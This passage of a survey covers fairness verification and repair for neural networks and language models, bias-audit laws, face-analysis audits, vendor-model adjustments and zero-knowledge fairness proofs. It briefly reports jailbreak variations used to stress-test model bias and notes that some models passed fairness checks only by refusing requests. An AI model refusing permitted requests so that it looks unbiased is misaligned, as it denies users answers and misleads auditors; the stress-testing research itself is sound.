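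They tried spreading the work over two cards. One method halved the peak memory, but in a six-layer network it shifted the bounds by more than 700, which made them useless. The other left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Adding cards can therefore allow a larger network to fit in memory, but the bounds still get looser with each layer.

The sentence-classification result is less relevant to language models than it looks. The designers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and the competitors verified only a small network, with 128 hidden units, that takes that list as input. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

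None of the 30 sets of tasks concerned fairness. But the 2026 competition introduced a file format that can describe properties involving several runs of a network. Individual fairness is such a property, so future competitions could include it.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proposes finding the circuit that handles one task inside a transformer, then using a solver to check claims about that circuit over a finite set of inputs. Such a proof would not cover the rest of the model.

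### Why the strict form is hard to state for text

Suppose the lender stops using income and g, and asks each applicant for a letter instead. There is no longer a single input to flip, because an applicant's sex may show in a name, a pronoun, a school, a sports club or a style of writing.

If the lender changes only the name, from Anna to Adam, the letter may still mention a girls' school. If it also changes the school, the two letters may describe educations of different quality. A verifier would need an exact rule for which letters differ only in the applicant's sex, and it's hard to write one that works for every letter.

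Basu and Chakraborty, in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 language models on 3,000 short cases from ten areas of high-stakes decision-making. They swapped people's names, race, credentials and prestige, and found an average bias of 5.8% from the credentials and prestige. A prestigious school can be a proxy for race or social class, so a test that changes only names could miss some of the bias.

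Language models' answers are also harder to compare, because a model may word the same answer differently each time and a harmless change to the prompt can alter its decision. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the name in a letter alters 6% of decisions and rewording the letter alters 5%, most of the 6% may have little to do with the name.

Even with an agreed rule, there would be far too many letters to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments. The paper concludes that practical verification has to cover sets of texts that can be described compactly, such as by a logical rule. It also argues against forcing a model to respond smoothly to every change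 in its input, because this would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

A lender can still check a small set of inputs completely. With 1,000 letters and 20 names, it could run the model on all 20,000 combinations. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the results are conclusive for those letters and names, but not for any others.

### Certifying a language model by sampling

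The alternative is to estimate how often a model's responses are biased. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that checking every input is futile, because some prompt will always produce a biased response. It also rejects randomised smoothing, a statistical method that certifies an averaged version of a model, because running the averaged version takes orders of magnitude more computation.

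The final version of that paper, by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, presents a program called LLMCert-B. It works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. For example, two prompts might ask the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
2. LLMCert-B draws a piece of text at random from a chosen distribution and adds it to the start of every prompt in the set.
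3. It sends the prompts to the model, and a second program, the bias detector, labels the set of responses as biased or unbiased.
4. It repeats this 50 times and calculates a range for the probability of an unbiased result.

The quantity it estimates is

C = Pr [ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ],

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts in a randomly drawn set, L is the language model, and D is the detector, which returns 0 if it finds no bias. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude prompts where the group matters to the right answer, such as a question about preparing to become a parent.

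The range comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of estimating a proportion from a sample. At 95% confidence, it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If all n samples are unbiased, the lower end of the range is therefore the value of p for which

pⁿ = 0.025.

With 50 samples, the lower end, p, is about 0.93, so a model that gave no biased responses in the sample could still give them about 7% of the time. The table shows how p rises with more samples.

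| Samples, all unbiased | Certified probability of an unbiased result |
|---|---|
| 50 | at least 92.9% |
| 370 | at least 99.0% |
| 1,000 | at least 99.6% |
| 3,700 | at least 99.9% |

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models with 250 pairs of prompts about gender and 48 about race. Each certificate took one or two minutes. When the added text was a random string, the certified ranges for the gender prompts averaged about 92% to 100% for every model.

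They also tried jailbreaks, which are texts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. The table shows the results for five models on the gender prompts. Its last column gives the average certified range when LLMCert-B added random variations on known jailbreaks.

| Model | Unbiased, no added text | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified range, random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |
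| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |

GPT-4's results are the best argument for LLMCert-B. The model looked almost perfect on both fixed tests, but the random variations exposed bias that those tests had missed. All nine models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But LLMCert-B needs only a model's responses, so an auditor could run it on a newer model without access to the weights.

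### How a statistical certificate differs from a proof

A proof of the strict form leaves no exceptions, while a statistical certificate allows some biased responses and can itself be wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of certificates, or about 12 of the 250 for gender, may give a range that misses the true probability.

The certificate also covers only the average result for text drawn at random from the chosen distribution, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for the worst prompt. A lender would need new certificates for its own prompts, because it can learn little about how a model evaluates loan applications from a certificate based on sentences about professions.

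The detector adds another source of error, since it agreed with human judgements of bias in only 76% of cases for the gender prompts. More samples would narrow the range for the detector's results, but they wouldn't make the detector more accurate.

A model can also pass a fairness check by refusing to answer, just as a lender can pass by refusing every applicant. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models were sometimes unbiased only because they declined the request. An auditor could check for this by reporting the share of refusals next to each certificate.

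Other tools now offer similar guarantees. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, includes a test that adds the same random text to matched prompts and checks whether the responses differ in meaning. NNV3, the general verifier by Tumlin and colleagues, has a sampling mode for networks too large for exact methods. They applied it to networks that analyse lung X-rays, not to language models.

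### Repairing a language model

ProF and similar repairs rely on tight bounds on a network's features, which nobody can yet calculate for a large language model. Developers therefore have to use methods without a proof, and the simplest is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies suggested that such instructions could eliminate bias in hiring decisions, but Karvonen and Marks found that they stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job and the employer.

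When bias appeared, it consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. A developer who assumed the opposite and pushed the model to favour women would have made it less fair, so developers have to measure the direction of the bias before attempting any repair.

Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while reading a text. They used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in these numbers that correlate with race and gender. They then neutralised those directions each time the model ran, leaving its weights unchanged.

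Suppose men's CVs average 3 along the gender direction and women's average 1. The edit could set every CV to 2 along that direction and leave everything else unchanged. This resembles fixing g at a constant in the lender's model, but it's less complete because the model may carry information about gender in other directions too.

The edit reduced bias to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all, including the realistic settings where instructions had failed. The models largely kept their performance. This is good evidence that the edit works for hiring, where race and gender should not matter, but the same edit could do harm in a medical conversation where the patient's sex affects the right advice.

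Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, can handle that distinction better. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) first showed that standard methods for improving a model's answers can make it less fair. Overall quality rose, but so did the differences in quality between demographic groups.

Their solution is to reward the model jointly for its answers to a matched pair of prompts. Suppose one pair of answers scores 8 and 6 for quality, and another scores 7 and 7. A reward based only on average quality is the same for both pairs, but a reward that also penalizes the gap is higher for the second. If the penalty were too large, the model could do well by giving both people equally poor answers.

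Demir and colleagues report that their method reduced the differences while preserving overall quality. In separate tests where demographic information was relevant to the answer, the models still adapted to it appropriately. This makes fine-tuning more suitable for a general assistant than a blanket edit, though it requires retraining the model.

### Combining repair with a certificate

None of these methods both repairs a language model and certifies the result. LLMCert-B certifies a model without changing it, and the two repairs are supported only by measured improvements. An auditor could combine the two kinds of method by running a statistical certifier on a model before and after a repair.

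An auditor would need more than 50 samples to show that a repair had worked, however. Suppose a repair cuts the share of biased pairs from 5% to 1%. With 50 pairs, an auditor might find two biased pairs before the repair and none after. The 95% ranges would be 0.5% to 13.7% before and 0% to 7.1% after. These overlap, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

With 1,000 pairs, the auditor would expect about 50 biased pairs before the repair and ten after, with ranges of 3.7% to 6.5% and 0.5% to 1.8%. These ranges no longer overlap, so the improvement would be clear. The pairs would have to be ones the developer had not used for the repair, since a model can learn to treat familiar names equally and still treat others differently.

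## Does finding bias lead anyone to fix it?

A bank that learns that its model discriminates can retrain the model, replace it or keep using it. Its choice depends largely on whether the law makes it expensive to keep using the model, and on whether the people who found the bias have control over the model. The table compares what four sets of rules require once someone has found bias.

| Rules | Duty once bias is found | Position in early December 2026 |
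|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish the audit figures | In force since July 2023, with little enforcement |
| EU AI Act, data rules | Take appropriate measures to mitigate the bias | Start postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | None for the model, but refused applicants can ask for a human review | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US disparate-impact law | Adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one works as well | In force, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it |

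### New York City: publish the figures

Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Each year, an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

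US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An audit that compares many groups has many chances to produce a low ratio, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

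Missing data could also hide low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are missing the information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

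Suppose 50 applicants in the example had not stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27%, if the tool selected none of them, to 60%, if it selected them all. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

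The audits can't show whether employers fixed anything. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the tool.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website. Among 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found only 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that the law requires. Employers that published neither may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can conclude that its recruiters make the final choice, and outsiders cannot easily check.

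New York State's Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

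The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but this law would still not require employers to change a tool that did badly.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. As with a bank that rejects a model, applicants benefit only if whatever replaced the tools is fairer.

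### The EU: examine the data and mitigate bias

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes most software for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. A developer that found bias and only published the figures would not meet this duty.

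The rule could catch a problem that fairness verifiers miss. A verifier that checks the strict form of individual fairness certifies the lender's model even though it uses career breaks as a proxy for sex. But a developer who examined the training records might notice that the lender had refused women at incomes where it approved men.

The Act sets no numerical limit on bias and does not specify whether to use individual or group fairness, so its effect depends largely on what regulators accept as "appropriate". The rule also concerns the data, so a model can still be unfair after a developer has cleaned its data. The Act lets developers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That should reduce the missing-data problem that weakened the New York audits.

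The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### Colorado: review the decision, not the model

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have come closer to a duty to repair, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and manage the risks those systems pose. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it also contained an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a duty the state's new law drops.

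Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after extensive opposition from industry and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies must tell people that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

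The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the system. A review could help a woman whom the lender refused at an income of 4. But her data are accurate, and the law does not require the company to correct a prediction or a score. Even if the reviewer approves her loan, the model stays the same and will refuse the next woman in her position. A company that had to keep reversing decisions might decide to retrain its model, but the law does not require it to.

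Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company could use that time to provide a missing notice, for example, but a biased model does not in itself violate this law.

Existing discrimination law still applies, however. People can sue both the company that uses a system and the one that developed it, and a court divides liability between them. Contracts that shift this liability from one to the other are void. A software vendor therefore has a reason to care about bias even if its customers have waived their claims against it.

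The law is due to start on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date for both this law and California's rules on automated decisions. Enforcement will probably be light at first. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding grace period because such a statement does not limit what the office does later.

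### Why the search for a better alternative is closest to a duty to repair

US discrimination law also covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. A case about hiring has up to three stages:

1. The person suing shows that a practice, such as a selection test, disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
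3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The last stage compares the model with other models the employer could have used. If a better one exists, keeping the current one can be illegal. The other three sets of rules don't include this comparison.

The lender's proxy rule approves applicants if income + 2b ≥ 5, where b is 1 for people who have never taken a career break. It approves 68% of men and 56% of women. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the rule still passes the four-fifths test, and it has a certificate for the strict form of individual fairness.

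Now suppose the lender ignores career breaks and approves everyone with an income of at least 3.8. It would approve 62% of each group, so it would make as many loans as before, assuming equal numbers of men and women apply. The applicants it adds all have higher incomes than the ones it drops. Since career breaks make no difference to repayment, the new rule should bring in at least as much money, provided that people with higher incomes are no worse at repaying. Anyone who found this rule would have a strong argument for the lender to adopt it.

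Methods for repairing and training models could supply such alternatives. When a developer trains several networks and finds two with the same accuracy but different levels of bias, as with AC-1 and AC-5, the fairer one is a candidate. Most cases are harder because the fairer model is slightly less accurate. ProF's repairs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.27 percentage points, and a court would have to decide whether a model with that loss still met the company's needs.

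The doctrine has other limits as a way to make companies repair their models. It works through lawsuits, so a company may use a biased model for years before anyone challenges it. The person suing has to find the alternative, which is difficult without access to the model or its data. The test also compares groups, so it may not help someone who receives a different decision because of their race if such cases are rare.

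Federal agencies have also withdrawn much of their support. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered them to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and workers can still sue under the three-stage test for employment that Congress wrote into law in 1991.

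Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general, including an allegation that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing of its automated system for bias, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. A company that operates nationally may therefore still have reason to look for alternatives, but the pressure to do so now depends much more on where its applicants live.

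### When public audits led to better models

The best-known evidence that an audit can lead to repair comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. It used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women.

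*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | In the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
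| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions of their programs within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates also fell. The companies did not narrow the gap by making the programs worse for everyone else.

This is good evidence that public audits can speed up repair, but it does not prove the audit caused all the improvement. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first audit, so they may also have improved without being named. The companies that were in it may already have been working on new versions. They also knew what kind of photos the auditors used, and the follow-up used the same photos, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faces.

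Researchers can no longer repeat the test on some of these companies' products. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender. Withdrawing a product also ends its errors, though by then the public debate was about much more than accuracy.

Several conditions made repair easier here than in lending or hiring. Anyone could check the right answer from a photo. More training photos of darker-skinned women would make the programs both fairer and more accurate, so the companies did not have to choose between the two. They also owned the models and could retrain them.

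### When the organisation cannot change the model

Many organisations buy their models and cannot retrain them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies what such an organisation can do about bias. Its example is a public college in Ontario, Canada, where an early warning system predicts which new students will not finish their course, so that advisers can offer them help.

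The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a replica of the same general type on 168,550 student records from the college. They treated the replica as sealed, as a vendor's contract would require, and tried six published methods that adjust a model's predictions afterwards. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 75.6% of domestic students and 91.6% of international students. The more harmful error was predicting success for a student who went on to fail, because no adviser would contact that student. The model made this error for 43.8% of the domestic students who failed and 56.3% of the international students who failed. The table shows the results of each method for reducing the differences between the two groups.

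| Method | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed, domestic / international | Struggling students missed, domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 942 | 79.4% / 91.6% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| A separate adjustment for each group | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Relabel borderline cases | 1,141 | 71.3% / 92.1% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
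| Flip predictions with a high bias score | 76 | 75.6% / 91.2% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
| Correct predictions that seem biased | 706 | 75.6% / 95.6% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
| Give each group the same success rate | 15,485 | 47.0% / 43.6% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

Only the last method brought the two groups close together, and it did so by flagging more than half of all students as at risk. A list that long would no longer help advisers decide whom to see first. McConvey and colleagues estimate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

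Two methods widened the gap. Both were set up to favour the smaller group, here the international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often. Under one of them, the share of struggling international students who would get no help rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

That failure reflects how the researchers set up the methods more than a problem with adjustment in general. When they set the relabelling method to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, it cut the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students instead of 43.8%. A prediction of success works against a student who needs help, so raising a group's predicted success rate is a strange way to help that group.

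The researchers use the term "fairness theatre" for an adjustment that improves the figures on a college's dashboard but leaves students no better off. In their clearest case, which concerns gender, the model had correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who went on to succeed and 93.1% of the men. One method almost closed that gap, raising the figures to 99.8% and 99.5%, by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. Repairing a credit model can also be fairness theatre if the repaired model gives almost everyone the same answer.

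The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the real system. They expect the exact error rates to differ elsewhere. The main problem should also occur at other colleges, because a college that can change only the outputs can't add better data or choose a different outcome to predict. Each method could only move errors from one group of students to another.

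The best time for an organisation in this position to demand a repair is before it signs the contract. McConvey and colleagues suggest that contracts should give buyers regular audits, the right to have the model retrained, and remedies if disparities exceed an agreed limit. A small college may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

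Vendors often keep their models secret, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify them. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, could show that a secret model has a fairness certificate.

The process has four steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but ties the company to them, because it can't find other weights that match the same code.
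2. The company runs a verifier on the model in private.
3. It produces a cryptographic proof that the verifier's calculation is correct for the committed weights.
4. A customer or regulator checks the proof against the commitment.

*FairProof* (2024) applies this idea to individual fairness. An applicant receives a decision, a certificate of how much another person could differ from them and still be guaranteed the same decision, and a proof that both came from the committed model. *FairZK* (2025) instead proves a limit on the difference between groups. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, so it doesn't have to prove a separate calculation for every person in a dataset. It generated a proof for a network with 47 million weights in under six minutes.

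Proofs about individuals have been harder to scale. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified but Private* that earlier work in this area could handle networks with only about 100 weights. Their system, PANDA, can handle networks with more than 2.9 million. It proves that small changes to one input leave a network's answer unchanged, a property called local robustness that is closely related to the relaxed form of individual fairness around one person. Each proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check.

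PANDA is faster because the company does the hard part of the calculation outside the proof. Like other verifiers, it needs straight lines that lie above and below each unit's curved response. Finding good lines takes a long search, but checking that a pair is valid takes only four simple comparisons. The proof has to cover only those comparisons, not how the company found the lines.

These proofs let a regulator trust a company's result without taking its word for it or getting access to the weights. The commitment also stops a company from verifying a fair model and then secretly using another one, as long as the company proves that each decision came from the committed model. Colorado's new law lets companies withhold their models' weights, but the proofs could weaken trade secrecy as an excuse, because a company could prove a property of the weights without disclosing them.

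The proofs do not make any model fairer, because the company verifies the model it already has. The cryptography then hides everything except the result. A lender that refuses everyone could prove that it meets the strict form, and so could the lender that uses career breaks as a proxy. The second lender's proof would hide the weight on career breaks, which anyone who could see the rule would notice at once.

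A voluntary system would also reveal little about bad models, because a company whose model failed could publish nothing. If a regulator required a proof, a company without one would have to repair its model or stop using it. The pressure to repair would then come from the regulator, and the cryptography would make the requirement easier for companies to accept.

### Can a certificate become an excuse?

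Critics of the New York audits worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a questionable product look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found several overstated claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version omitted the number of people in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

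A mathematical certificate could be an even better excuse, because "proven fair" sounds final. If a woman complained about the proxy rule, the lender could show her a valid proof that sex never changes its decisions. With that proof, a manager might see no reason to check approval rates, and a regulator with few staff might focus on companies that had no proof.

Defenders of verification can reply that companies already have the excuse of not knowing whether their models discriminate. A counterexample removes that excuse and is much harder to dismiss than an average across thousands of applicants. The companies in *Gender Shades* improved their programs after outsiders published specific failures.

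The law can also limit the protection a certificate gives. Under Colorado's new law, compliance is no defence against a claim under any other law. In a disparate-impact case, a certificate for the strict form would not show whether the model disadvantages women as a group, which is the main question.

This reply works best when someone other than the company chooses the property and publishes the result. A company that controls both can pick a property its model already meets and keep any counterexamples to itself. It may have a legal reason to withhold them, since a record of known bias could help someone who sues. DLA Piper advises employers in New York to consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such reviews confidential. This confidentiality may encourage employers to look for problems they would otherwise avoid, but applicants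 may never learn what the review found.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep the old ones available. The same rule applied to fairness verification would have to cover counterexamples and undecided results as well as certificates. Anyone could then see whether a company had repaired a model after it failed, or had only changed the fairness property being checked until the model passed.
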